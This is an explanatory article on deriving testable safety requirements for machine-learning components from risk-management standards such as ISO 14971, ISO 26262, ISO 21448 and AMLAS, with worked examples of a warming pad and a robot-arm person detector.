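# Deriving testable safety requirements for machine-learning components from risk-management standards

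## What do risk-management standards require?

Risk-management standards set out how a manufacturer should find the ways a product could hurt people, judge how serious they are, and reduce the risk. Committees of engineers, manufacturers and regulators write them, and bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish them. Makers of medical devices use ISO 14971, carmakers use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and builders of industrial control systems use IEC 61508, from which ISO 26262 was adapted. Aircraft manufacturers use guidelines from the American society SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE. Following a standard is formally voluntary, but a manufacturer that ignores the one for its sector will usually have trouble satisfying the regulator.

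Most of these documents are process standards, which prescribe activities and records but leave the properties of the finished product to the manufacturer. A company that follows ISO 14971 ends up with a plan, a list of hazards and a file of decisions, but the standard sets no limit on how often its device may fail. Engineers have long-standing practices for filling that gap, but these suit relays and ordinary computer code and fit machine learning (ML) badly. An ML component is the part of a system that contains one or more trained models, together with the processing before and after them. The ML model is the trained function itself, such as a neural network that labels one image. The practical problem is to get from a prescribed process to a requirement for such a component that a test could show to be violated, such as a limit on the share of pedestrians it may miss.

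### Harm, hazard and risk

In ISO 14971, *harm* means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as heat, electricity or a wrong diagnosis. A hazard can cause harm only in a *hazardous situation*, where people, property or the environment are exposed to it. *Severity* measures how bad the possible consequences are. *Probability* is how likely the harm is to occur, and engineers often calculate it by multiplying the chance that the hazardous situation arises by the chance that it then leads to harm.

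*Risk* is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO (2026) repeats this definition in the final draft of its guidance on machine learning in medical devices. It warns against using the other common definition, from business management, in which risk is any effect of uncertainty on objectives. *Risk control* means choosing and carrying out measures that reduce a risk to a set level or keep it there. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after those measures.

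IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial systems, uses nearly the same vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that reprints the standard's definitions, describes safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. The car industry usually uses the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk", and none of these definitions sets a numerical limit.

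### One device through the process

This example uses an invented device, an electric warming pad for patients recovering from surgery, and invented figures. The pad contains a heating element, a thermostat and a relay that switches the current, but no software.

The manufacturer starts with a plan that assigns responsibilities and sets out which risks it will accept. ISO 14971 requires top management to define a policy for setting these acceptance criteria, but does not supply the criteria. For example, a manufacturer might decide to accept fewer than one serious burn per million uses.

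Next, in the analysis, the engineers write down the intended use and the misuse they can reasonably foresee, such as a nurse folding the pad double so that it traps heat. The hazard is heat, the hazardous situation is the relay sticking closed under a sedated patient who can neither feel the pad nor move off it, and the harm is a deep burn. From the supplier's data and the service records of older pads, the engineers estimate that the relay sticks once in 10,000 uses and that one in ten of these failures burns the patient before anyone notices. Multiplying the two rates gives one serious burn per 100,000 uses.

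The company then evaluates the risk by comparing the estimate with its limit. The estimate is ten times the limit, so the risk needs control. ISO 14971 and IEC 61508 share an order of preference for controls. A safer design comes first. Here that could be a weaker heating element that never reaches a burning temperature, but it would warm a cold patient too slowly. Protective devices come second, and information for users, such as a warning label, comes last because it only works on people who read it. The company chooses a protective device, a separate thermal cut-out that disconnects the current at 43 °C and fails once in 1,000 demands. If the cut-out and the relay fail independently, serious burns fall to one per 100 million uses. The company needs to check that the failures are independent, since a single voltage surge could weld both sets of contacts.

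The manufacturer must verify that the cut-out is in the product and that it works. The manufacturer must also look for risks that the cut-out introduces, such as leaving the patient too cold by tripping too readily. It then judges the residual risk, for each hazard and for the device as a whole, against the medical benefit.

After release, the company collects complaints and service reports. Suppose hospitals report four stuck relays in the first 10,000 uses, when the company had estimated one. The cut-out still keeps the burn risk far below the limit, but the estimate looks wrong, so the company has to reopen the analysis.

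The process produced a testable requirement to disconnect at 43 °C. ISO 14971 required the company to look for the hazard, control it and verify the control, but none of the figures came from the standard. The 43 °C limit came from physiology, the one-in-a-million figure from company policy, and the failure rates of the parts from the supplier's records.

### How other sectors grade risk

IEC 61508 deals with *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on protective and control systems working correctly. Its central idea is the *safety function*, which brings equipment into a safe state, or keeps it there, for one specific hazardous event. The thermal cut-out performs a safety function. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how much risk it must remove. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure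 per 100,000 hours, and each higher level divides the permitted rate by ten.

ISO 26262 adapts the scheme to road vehicles. Engineers rate every hazardous event on severity, on how often the driving situation occurs, and on how easily the driver could control the outcome. Together, the three ratings give either an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or the label "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW argued the safety of its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, and uses lane keeping to show how the grading works. A sudden extreme steering torque would throw the car out of its lane even with the driver's hands on the wheel, so preventing it rates ASIL D. A simple limiter on the steering force can prevent it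 without cameras or any understanding of the road. A gentle drift out of the lane usually rates QM because the driver can correct it.

ISO 26262 covers only the malfunctioning behaviour of safety-related electrical and electronic systems. Analysts who follow it assume that the specification is safe and look only for departures from it. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that hits a pothole at full speed. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow for bad road surfaces, the car has not malfunctioned, and the analysis will not produce a requirement about potholes.

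ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, which arise even when everything works as built. Simkin (2021) reproduces the standard's wording in a set of slides, which says that the cause may lie in an insufficient specification of what the vehicle should do, or in insufficient specification or performance of the electronic elements that do it. For example, neither a camera blinded by low sun nor an intact neural network that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post has a fault in the ISO 26262 sense. Work under ISO 21448 therefore centers on driving scenarios, repeated rounds of improvement, and monitoring in the field after release. It also allows limits on failure rates. For the gentle lane drift, Werling and colleagues suggest an illustrative limit of one failure per 1,000 hours, which a test fleet could demonstrate.

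The division between faults and insufficient performance works well as long as a driver can catch what the simple mechanisms miss. Werling and colleagues argue that it fails once the driver may look away, because safety then depends heavily on the perception system under both standards, and engineers have to keep two sets of terms and documents consistent. They avoid the usual names for the two fields, sensibly reasoning that no one intends a car to overlook a pedestrian.

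Under the European and American rules for large aeroplanes, engineers classify each failure condition by the severity of its worst effect, and this class directly determines how often the condition may occur on average. The class also normally determines how strictly they must develop any software that could contribute to the condition.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level |
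|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aeroplane, many deaths | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | About 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |

These figures apply to failure conditions of the aeroplane's systems, which include sensors, wiring, computers and code. Engineers can combine the hardware's failure rates and compare the total with the limit. For the software, the analysis uses a letter denoting its assurance level instead of a failure rate.

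### Why software gets a level of rigour and no failure rate

Relays wear out, and testing enough of them for long enough gives a failure rate that will hold for the next relay of the same make in similar service. Software fails for a different reason, because it doesn't wear. For example, a program that divides by zero when the altitude reads exactly 0 will do so every time the altitude reads 0 and at no other time. IEC 61508 calls this a *systematic failure*, which follows deterministically from a cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. How often it occurs in service depends on how often the triggering input occurs. Usually nobody knows which input that is, because an engineer who knew would have fixed the program.

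According to ISO/IEC, safety engineering focused on the likelihood and consequences of random failures when safety functions were purely hardware. As software took over, attention shifted to the mistakes people make during design and development. Standards therefore set levels of rigor for software development. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, requires developers at level A to link every requirement to the code that implements it, and to show through testing that each condition in every decision can change the outcome on its own. Most of these requirements do not apply at level D. DO-178C also states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety engineers may not use it as one in their calculations.

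So meeting a level means that developers have done the work it specifies. It is reasonable to believe that more of this work makes software more dependable, and the record of airliner software supports that belief, but the levels are based much more on the consensus of experienced engineers than on measurement. This approach also has preconditions that were easy to overlook while all software met them. Someone has to write down beforehand what the program must do, a reviewer has to be able to trace each requirement into the code, and developers have to be able to find and remove the cause of any error that a test exposes.

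### What a trained model changes

In supervised learning, the type of machine learning that certification engineers have mostly studied, developers collect examples that pair an input, such as an image, with the correct answer. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, often many millions of numbers, until its answers on these *training data* are close to the correct ones. The developers then run the model on *test data*, a separate set not used in training. Fresh examples are needed to detect *overfitting*, in which a model scores well on its training data by fitting accidental patterns in them. Answering correctly on inputs outside the training data is called *generalisation*. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, attributes a model's errors to three causes. First, even the best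 function that the chosen type of model can express may differ from the true one. Second, the training data are only a sample, so the function that fits them best may not be the most accurate on other inputs. Third, the algorithm may stop before it finds the function that best fits the training data. Adding data mainly reduces the second kind of error.

Developers do not write the rule by which an ML model recognises a pedestrian. Delseny and colleagues explain that data determine the behaviour of an ML component, whereas instructions determine that of a classical algorithm. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) goes further and treats the data as the specification. This specification is always incomplete, since no developer can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Tracing a requirement into the code also no longer serves its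 purpose, because a reviewer who opens the parameter file will find no line that deals with pedestrians.

Repairing every error does not work any better. Werling and colleagues imagine a requirement that an automated car detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre along the road. Intensive testing will always find violations. Developers can improve the system, but they can never be certain that it will meet the requirement under a new combination of light, weather and clothing. According to the National Academies, ML perception stays imperfect partly because training data has gaps, people mislabel images, and models tend to do worse on rare cases than on common ones. Models also learn to rely on misleading features, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied on the snow in the background.

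A trained model thus resembles both a relay and a program. Its errors are systematic, like a program's. If a frozen network mislabels an image, it will give that image the same wrong label again, rounding aside. Delseny and colleagues call ML algorithms fundamentally stochastic, which is true of most training but describes the finished model only loosely, since chance enters mainly through its inputs. But the model makes errors often enough for an engineer to count them on a sample, as one counts stuck relays. Engineers can therefore estimate a failure frequency for the model, which the standards had given up on doing for software.

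A relay's failure rate depends on heat and load, which engineers know how to state, but a model's error rate depends on the whole mix of inputs. The National Academies mention medical imaging systems that are trained on data from a university hospital and then perform worse in a hospital treating mostly military veterans or people from rural areas. Any figure for a model's errors therefore means little without a description of the operating domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to work) and of how often each of those conditions occurs.

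### The supplements for machine learning

In early 2024 ISO/IEC found that mature functional-safety standards did not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbade it. Committees in each sector have since been writing supplements, and several have taken longer than planned.

For medical devices, the supplement is ISO/TS 24971-2, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to devices that use ML. ISO put a first final draft (ISO, 2025) to a vote between August and November 2025, held a second vote from February to May 2026, and published the document in June 2026. It does not cover devices that use large language models or other generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) notes that the guide adds no processes or requirements to those in ISO 14971, so manufacturers still have to set their own numbers.

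ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024. Werling and colleagues object that it assumes someone has already derived error limits for the AI component from a target for the whole vehicle. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026 and plans to replace it with a series of standards numbered 8800. It has registered the part containing the general requirements as a new project.

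The 2024 ISO/IEC report, TR 5469, is the general supplement to IEC 61508. As a technical report, it provides information and contains no requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says a successor is needed because gaps in the existing general standards make it hard for industries to adopt AI in safety-critical systems. That successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside the existing functional-safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project entry. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 will give examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, so that part is still several stages from publication.

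EUROCAE and SAE are still preparing a joint document, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983, on developing and assuring aeronautical systems that contain ML. As of December 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December, and lists the supporting information and worked use cases for June 2027. So far, the working group has published only a statement of concerns in 2020 and a taxonomy in 2024.

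## What makes a safety requirement testable?

A requirement is testable if someone has fixed in advance which observations would count as a violation. A manufacturer that sets its own numbers can still write a requirement that no test could contradict. Similarly, in general engineering, the International Council on Systems Engineering's *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) calls a requirement verifiable if its wording lets someone verify the finished product to the approving authority's satisfaction. Without such wording, designers and testers may interpret the same requirement differently.

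Developers cannot be certain that a trained model will meet a requirement on every new input. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, therefore recommend stating an acceptable threshold as clearly as possible. That takes expertise in both risk management and machine learning, because someone has to translate statistical confidence into risk criteria.

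### From "reliably" to a limit

In this invented example, a factory robot arm works inside a marked zone on the floor. A camera above the zone feeds an ML component, the detector, which sends the arm a stop signal when a person enters. The hazard is the moving arm. The edge of the zone is 2 metres from the nearest point the arm can reach, and the arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop after the signal.

The first draft of the requirement is "The system shall reliably detect people." NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for engineers, lists "safe", "robust" and words ending in "-ly" as unverifiable, so "reliably" must be removed. Even with that word removed, the manufacturer could argue after an accident that the hall was too dark, or that the detector did find the person, but two seconds late. Each row of the table adds one part to the requirement and rules out one such argument.

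| Part | Wording for the robot | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Component version | Detector 3.2, meaning the camera, the trained model and the signal software | Testing one model and installing another |
| Operating domain | Upright adults walking at up to 1.6 metres per second, in light of at least 200 lux | Disputes after a miss about whether the conditions counted |
| Unit counted | One entry, meaning one person crossing the edge of the zone inwards | Hiding a missed person among thousands of correct images |
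| Observable failure | No stop signal within 0.5 seconds of the crossing, as timed by a pressure mat | Differing opinions on what "detect" means |
| Limit | At most 1 missed entry in 1,000 | The vagueness of "reliably" |
| Sampling rule | A random draw from the factory's recorded mix of people, clothing, routes and lighting, with no training data in it | Choosing easy entries |
| Confidence level | 95% | Passing a short test by luck |
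| Decision rule | Test 5,000 entries and accept the detector if it misses none or one | Stopping while the score looks good, or moving the limit afterwards |

The finished requirement is that, within its operating domain, detector 3.2 shall miss at most 1 entry in 1,000, shown with 95% confidence. The confidence level means that a detector that misses more than 1 entry in 1,000 must have no more than a 5% chance of passing the test. In a test with 5,000 entries, the detector can therefore miss at most one and still pass.

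The choice of unit matters because two detectors can have the same miss rate by image but differ in how well they protect people. At 20 images per second, a person's five-second entry produces 100 images. A detector that misses the person in one image of every entry has a miss rate of 1% by image, and still stops the arm every time. A detector that misses one person in a hundred for the whole entry also has a miss rate of 1% by image, but that person walks up to a moving arm. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) makes a similar point about the requirement to "detect a pedestrian in the road". Engineers have to define what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, and how many consecutive errors it can tolerate.

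Software can help check such wording by finding missing information, but a person still has to judge what the words mean. Arief, Khatim and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*, describe a tool that stores each requirement as a set of fields, including its rationale, verification method and acceptance criteria. They planted defects in 36 requirements to test the tool's wording checker. It flagged every removal of the acceptance criteria. When they added the words "fast and user-friendly", it raised an alarm in 17 cases, and only because the word "and" triggered a different rule. It never flagged an added second obligation.

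### Refuting a limit and supporting it

A single miss would refute a requirement that the detector shall never miss an entry, but no finite number of successful tests could verify it. INCOSE advises against "never" and "always" for this reason. Such a requirement is a poor one for a trained model because a long enough test will almost certainly reveal a miss.

Mathematical proof can sometimes verify requirements that sampling can't. Arief and colleagues give the example of a network that scores how blurred a medical image is. The score must stay above a threshold for every image in a given set, under every change to the pixels up to a stated size. No sample covers all those changes, but a verification program can calculate bounds that hold for all of them. If the program fails to certify an image, the result is inconclusive because the bounds may be too loose, and a verdict of "fail" requires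 a concrete image that breaks the requirement.

A limit of 1 in 1,000 allows some misses, so a single miss is weak evidence that a detector exceeds it. A detector exactly at the limit would miss at least one person in 63% of batches of 1,000 entries, and two or more in 26%. To show that a detector fails the limit, a test needs a count that would be very unlikely if the detector met it. In the test of 5,000 entries, ten or more misses are enough, because a detector at the limit would miss that many only about 3% of the time. Zero or one miss is good evidence that the detector meets the limit, because a detector at the limit would miss so few only about 4% of the time. Two to nine misses are inconclusive. For example, four misses give a measured rate of 0.8 in 1,000, which is below the limit, but a detector at the limit would have four or fewer misses 44% of the time.

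Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, built this three-way verdict into a test of car detectors that use laser scans. Their requirement limits the share of wrong detections among those the detector passes to the vehicle's motion planner. They calculate a confidence interval for that share. The detector meets the limit if the whole interval is at or below it, and exceeds the limit if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the verdict is "not determined". They recorded and dated the limits and the permitted error probability before computing any outcome.

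Their results depended heavily on the unit they counted. When they treated each scan as independent, 168 of 240 outcomes were decided one way or the other. But consecutive scans show the same cars on the same road, so they later added an analysis that counted whole recorded sequences. Only 5 outcomes were then decided, and none of those concerned the limits they had set as real targets. The robot test could go wrong in the same way. If 20 volunteers make 250 entries each and the model cannot detect one volunteer's grey overalls, the misses will cluster in that volunteer's entries, and the 5,000 entries will contain far less information than 5,000 independent ones would.

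When test data neither support nor refute the claim that the detector meets its limit for missed people, the release decision depends on the burden of proof. Suppose the detector misses four people in 5,000 entries, and this result is inconclusive. The manufacturer may sell the detector if the rule blocks a release only when the data refute the claim, but not if the rule requires data that support it.

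Under the first rule, a manufacturer benefits from running a small test. With only 100 entries, two misses are needed to refute the limit, so a detector that misses 1 entry in 100, ten times the limit, would pass about 74% of the time. Under the second rule, 100 entries without a miss would not be enough to pass; the manufacturer would need about 3,000. The second rule also fails many detectors that meet the limit. One that misses 1 entry in 2,000, half the limit, would pass the 5,000-entry test only 29% of the time, and a detector has to miss as few as 1 in 10,000 to pass about nine times in ten. For a safety requirement, the second rule still seems clearly better, because the manufacturer can pay for a longer test and the worker beside the arm can do nothing about missing data.

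### Assume-guarantee contracts

An ordinary camera cannot find people in complete darkness, so the requirement has to depend on conditions. Engineers often write this as an *assume-guarantee contract*, in which a component owes its guarantee only while stated assumptions about its inputs hold. Burton gives the basic form:

For every input *i*: A(*i*) ⇒ G(*i*, M(*i*))

Here A stands for the assumptions, M(*i*) is the component's output for that input, and G is the set of conditions the output must meet. Nobody can prove this for every input to a complex model, so Burton also gives a probabilistic version. It requires a set share of the inputs that satisfy A, weighted by how often each occurs in operation, to produce outputs that satisfy G. For the robot, that share is at least 0.999. Burton adds that nobody can know those frequencies perfectly in a domain as complex as road traffic, so any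 measured failure rate is an approximation.

When the assumption A is false, the formula holds whatever the component does. If the lights fail and the detector misses a worker, the detector still satisfies its contract. Another part of the system, such as a light sensor that stops the arm below 200 lux, has to deal with darkness. The system is safe only if, for each assumption, another component guarantees it or someone has checked that it holds in the factory.

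Contracts can also help engineers derive a component's requirement. *Pacti* (2023) presents a tool that calculates what a self-driving vehicle's object detector must guarantee, given a safety contract for the vehicle and a contract for its controller. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a separate contract for each operating situation and a method for combining them into one overall guarantee. A factory could use this to set different terms for the day and night shifts.

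A vague assumption can make a requirement impossible to violate. Suppose the robot's contract assumes "normal working conditions" without defining them. Whenever the detector misses someone, the manufacturer can point to a shadow or an unusual jacket and conclude that conditions were not normal. No observation can then count against the requirement, even though it specifies a limit, a unit and a confidence level. A precise assumption causes the same problem if nobody checks whether it holds. If the contract assumes light above 200 lux but nobody records the light level, nobody can show that a miss happened under the assumed conditions.

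In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 research papers on the control, verification and runtime checking of computer-controlled physical systems. They counted only assumptions that could turn out false, and excluded statements such as that the environment "behaves reasonably". Even among these, they found that researchers often underspecified assumptions about sensing and perception and rarely stated those about neural networks explicitly, although ML components depend heavily on both.

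A sensor can monitor some assumptions during operation, such as the light level. But *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that not every property engineers verify at design time can be monitored directly in service. No sensor can show at a given moment whether the factory's people and clothing still resemble those in the test, so someone has to compare records over weeks. When a sensor can monitor an assumption, the contract can count a miss against the detector unless the log shows that the assumption did not hold, for example because the light was below 200 lux.

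### Testable but not sufficient

Suppose detector 3.2 passes its test, and then a worker sees a part jam and runs into the zone at 4 metres per second. The worker covers the 2 metres in 0.5 seconds. The detector is allowed that long to send its signal, and the arm needs another 0.5 seconds to stop, so the arm hits the worker even though the detector met its requirement. The timing only protects people who move at up to 2 metres per second, and the test only covered people who walk.

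*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) explains the underlying principle, from the software researchers Zave and Jackson, that a machine's specification and the assumptions about its surroundings must together imply what people need. Here they need an arm that does not hit anyone, but the assumption that everybody walks was false. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask separately whether requirements are well defined, complete and valid. They call requirements valid if meeting them reduces the risk to a level that is tolerable and as low as is reasonably practicable.

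The robot's requirement is also incomplete, because a detector that sends a stop signal all day never misses an entry. The manufacturer needs a second requirement that limits false stops, or the staff will soon switch the detector off. Patel and Jung measured a similar effect in their single-scan analysis. They set a cut-off to reject uncertain detections and applied it unchanged in new conditions, such as rain. Where it kept wrong detections within a limit of 1%, it let through at most 29% of the correct ones. The motion planner would not receive the real cars whose detections were rejected.

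A requirement can also limit the wrong quantity. If the robot's zone is empty 99% of the time, a detector that never reports anyone is 99% accurate. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) calls for performance requirements on the specific outputs that the system's safety assessment identified as safety-related, not just generic performance measures. But when Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, asked 22 practitioners which properties they usually test, or should test, accuracy was by far the most common answer.

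Lewis and colleagues also distinguish properties that developers can test on an ML component alone from those that require a test of the whole system. Developers can test the detector's response time on the component, but whether the arm stops before it reaches a person also depends on the brakes and wiring, so the manufacturer has to test that on the complete robot. Neither test would have revealed that workers run, because both were based on the walking speed. Someone has to find that out by watching the factory floor before writing the requirement.

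## How is a requirement extracted from a process standard?

ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to identify hazards, and an auditor can confirm compliance by finding a documented list. Two manufacturers can both comply and end up with different lists. Engineers can derive a product requirement such as "send a stop signal within 0.5 seconds" only by carrying out the clause on a particular machine, because the clause itself contains nothing about robot arms, braking times or walking speeds.

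For the robot arm with the camera above its zone, the chain from clause to test could look like this:

| Step | Result for the robot arm | Source of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | The manufacturer shall identify hazards | The standard |
| Hazard analysis | The moving arm strikes a person who has entered the zone | A study of the robot and the people around it |
| System requirement | The arm shall stand still before a person can reach it | The decision to monitor the zone instead of fencing it off |
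| Allocation to the ML component | The detector shall send a stop signal within 0.5 seconds of a crossing, and miss at most 1 entry in 1,000 | Distances, walking speed, braking time and the accepted risk |
| Requirement on the model | The model shall report the person in at least two of the first eight images, in 999 of 1,000 entries | The camera's image rate and the signal software |
| Requirement on the data | Training and test images shall show every type of work clothing in the factory, in light of at least 200 lux | A survey of the factory |
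| Test | 5,000 entries, with at most one missed | Statistics and the chosen confidence level |

The time limit follows from the layout. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second takes 1.25 seconds to cover the 2 metres to the arm, and the arm needs 0.5 seconds to stop. Of the remaining 0.75 seconds, the manufacturer allows 0.5 seconds for detection and keeps the rest as a margin. The requirement on the model also depends on the signal software, which stops the arm once the model has reported a person in two images. The camera takes 20 images per second, so eight fit into the first 0.4 seconds of the detection time, leaving 0.1 seconds for computing.

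Engineers can measure some of this content, such as the braking time. The manufacturer chose the rest, and could have picked another margin, another rule for the number of images or another limit on missed entries and still complied with the clause.

### Finding the hazards

Engineers use several established methods to search for hazards systematically. One of these, the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), comes from the chemical industry. The team combines each flow in a design with guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than", then asks what each combination would mean and what harm it could do. For the detector's stop signal, "late" could lead the team to write, "The signal comes 0.9 seconds after the crossing, and the arm is still moving when the person reaches it."

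A *fault tree* starts from the accident and works backwards. Engineers write down the events that could cause it and join them with AND gates, where all the events must occur together, and OR gates, where one is enough. For the robot, the tree might show that a missed entry is enough to let the arm strike a person, because no second sensor guards the zone. If the manufacturer adds a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm when somebody breaks one, the tree gains an AND gate, because both sensors must now fail before the arm can strike someone. The detector may then miss more people for the same overall risk, provided that steam or dust does not block both sensors at once.

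*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers diagram the controllers and their commands, then ask when it would be dangerous to give each command, omit it, give it at the wrong time, or end it too soon. For the robot, the last question could lead them to a case where the detector withdraws the stop signal while a person crouching behind a workpiece is still in the zone. The requirement on missed entries does not cover this case, because the detector detected the person entering, so the manufacturer needs another requirement for people who remain in the zone.

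These methods organise what the participants know, so the participants would miss the running workers unless one of them had seen them or thought to ask. The methods also don't set an acceptable error rate for a trained model. A HAZOP can establish that a late signal is dangerous, but the engineers still have to decide how rare late signals must be.

### AMLAS

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* is the most detailed public method for the steps after the hazard analysis. It divides the work into six stages, each of which adds to the component's safety case, the structured argument that the component is acceptably safe in a stated use. Developers repeat earlier stages when a later one exposes a problem.

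| Stage | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Determine which safety requirements the ML component must meet, and in what surroundings |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into measurable requirements on the model |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, test them internally and select one |
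| 5. Verification | Test the selected model against its requirements on separate data |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model and test whether the system still meets its safety requirements |

Scoping needs four inputs: the system's safety requirements and descriptions of the operating environment, the system and the ML component. The resulting requirement must not mention any ML technique or metric. For the robot, it would concern sending a stop signal within half a second and would not mention recall. Developers must account for other safeguards, such as the light curtain, and for people who check the output. In cancer screening, the requirement depends on whether a clinician examines each image independently and whether that clinician has come to trust the machine too much. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*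 that this context distinguishes a safety claim from a performance claim. A model can have the same recall in two hospitals while the risk to patients differs.

The safety argument for the component explicitly assumes that the system's engineers defined the allocated requirements correctly. Evidence for that assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system. This division of labour is reasonable, but completing all six stages cannot make up for a mistake in the allocated requirements. AMLAS reduces this danger by requiring developers to analyse the model's outputs for new failure modes and report the results to the system's engineers.

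In the requirements stage, developers must write requirements for both performance and robustness. *Performance* means a quantity such as the share of people found. *Robustness* means that the model keeps performing well on inputs that resemble its training data but differ in some way, such as a wet floor or a dirty lens. Neither quantity measures risk, so developers must also consider the consequences of each kind of error. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than reading it as 70 mph, although each counts as one error.

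AMLAS describes a "semantic gap" between what people want from the component and what the written requirements express. The gap was easier to tolerate when a trained person, such as a driver or a doctor, made the decision, because that person could interpret "tolerable risk" case by case and society held them accountable. When a model makes the decision, domain experts and developers have to decide what the term means during design.

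Developers then have to validate the requirements, usually by expert review or in simulation. In simulation, they build a system that meets the requirements and see whether accidents still happen. For the robot, they could simulate a detector that always sends its signal after exactly 0.5 seconds. If the simulated workers sometimes ran, the arm would hit them, and the developers would learn that the requirement was wrong before they had trained a model. This seems to me the most useful check in the method, because it can find a bad requirement that no test of the component would expose.

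The data stage turns the requirements into four properties that the data must have: relevance to the place of use, completeness across its conditions, accurate labels, and balance between groups and classes. AMLAS illustrates balance with a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure, whose training data came 93.6% from men, although doctors would use it for women too. On labelling, it reports that an unchanged model for eye images made 30% fewer errors after three retina specialists settled the correct labels by discussion instead of majority vote. A limit on a model's error rate is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies who decides the right answer, and how.

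AMLAS gives less guidance on setting numerical thresholds. One of its example requirements is that a component shall identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, but AMLAS does not derive that figure from a hazard. It lists possible sources for a manufacturer's risk acceptance criteria, such as the performance of an existing system, other standards and the views of experts and users, and treats the resulting criteria as an input.

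### Tracing and justifying

ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's document on AI, has rules for linking these steps. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) sets out these rules and applies them to a stop-sign detector. Each refined safety requirement must trace to its origin, which can be a requirement that the vehicle's engineers assigned to the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a possible cause of poor performance, such as glare. Requirements on datasets must trace to safety requirements.

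A trace only records that two requirements belong together, so ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to justify why the refined requirements are reasonable for achieving the original ones, or for preventing or reducing the weaknesses they address. To justify linking "two of the first eight images" to "a stop signal within 0.5 seconds" for the robot, developers have to write down the image rate, the computing time and the behaviour of the signal software, so that a reviewer can notice when one of them changes.

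Developers must also report to the team responsible for the vehicle if the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them for only part of the *input space*, the range of inputs it may receive. Suppose tests show that detector 3.2 stays within its limit only above 300 lux. Under a rule like this, the ML team must tell the robot's engineers, who can install lamps or raise the threshold of the light sensor. If the ML team only changed "200" to "300" in its own documents and declared the detector compliant, the sensor would still let the arm run at 250 lux, where the detector misses too many people.

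Finally, every test case for an AI component must include pass/fail criteria, and the test cases together must adequately verify the safety requirements within the specified input space. This rule comes closest to requiring testability. Developers must define failure, but they can choose the threshold. A developer who wrote "pass if the model finds half the people" would comply. Only the justification rule could prevent this, and it depends on what a reviewer accepts as reasonable. Hawkins's example begins with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles but doesn't state the number.

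### Where the guidance runs out

*Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (SACE) is the companion to AMLAS for whole systems. In the first four of its eight stages, engineers describe the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, develop a concept for safe operation, and set requirements for each level of the design. The other four cover the design itself, hazardous failures, the system's behavior outside its intended context, and verification. SACE stops before the requirements for individual components, which AMLAS covers.

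Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed the research on this handover. They found that neither SACE nor AMLAS, both of which Hawkins co-wrote, explains in detail how to structure a clear safety requirement for an ML component, what criteria to assess it by, or how to show that it traces to the system's requirements. People who have used the guidance report the same difficulty. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, which presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, describes AMLAS and ISO 21448 as high-level guidance whose details engineers must work out for each case. *The missing link* (2022) describes a related gap in automated driving, where safety cases state requirements for the whole vehicle, but proposals for perception components lack an argument connecting them to those requirements.

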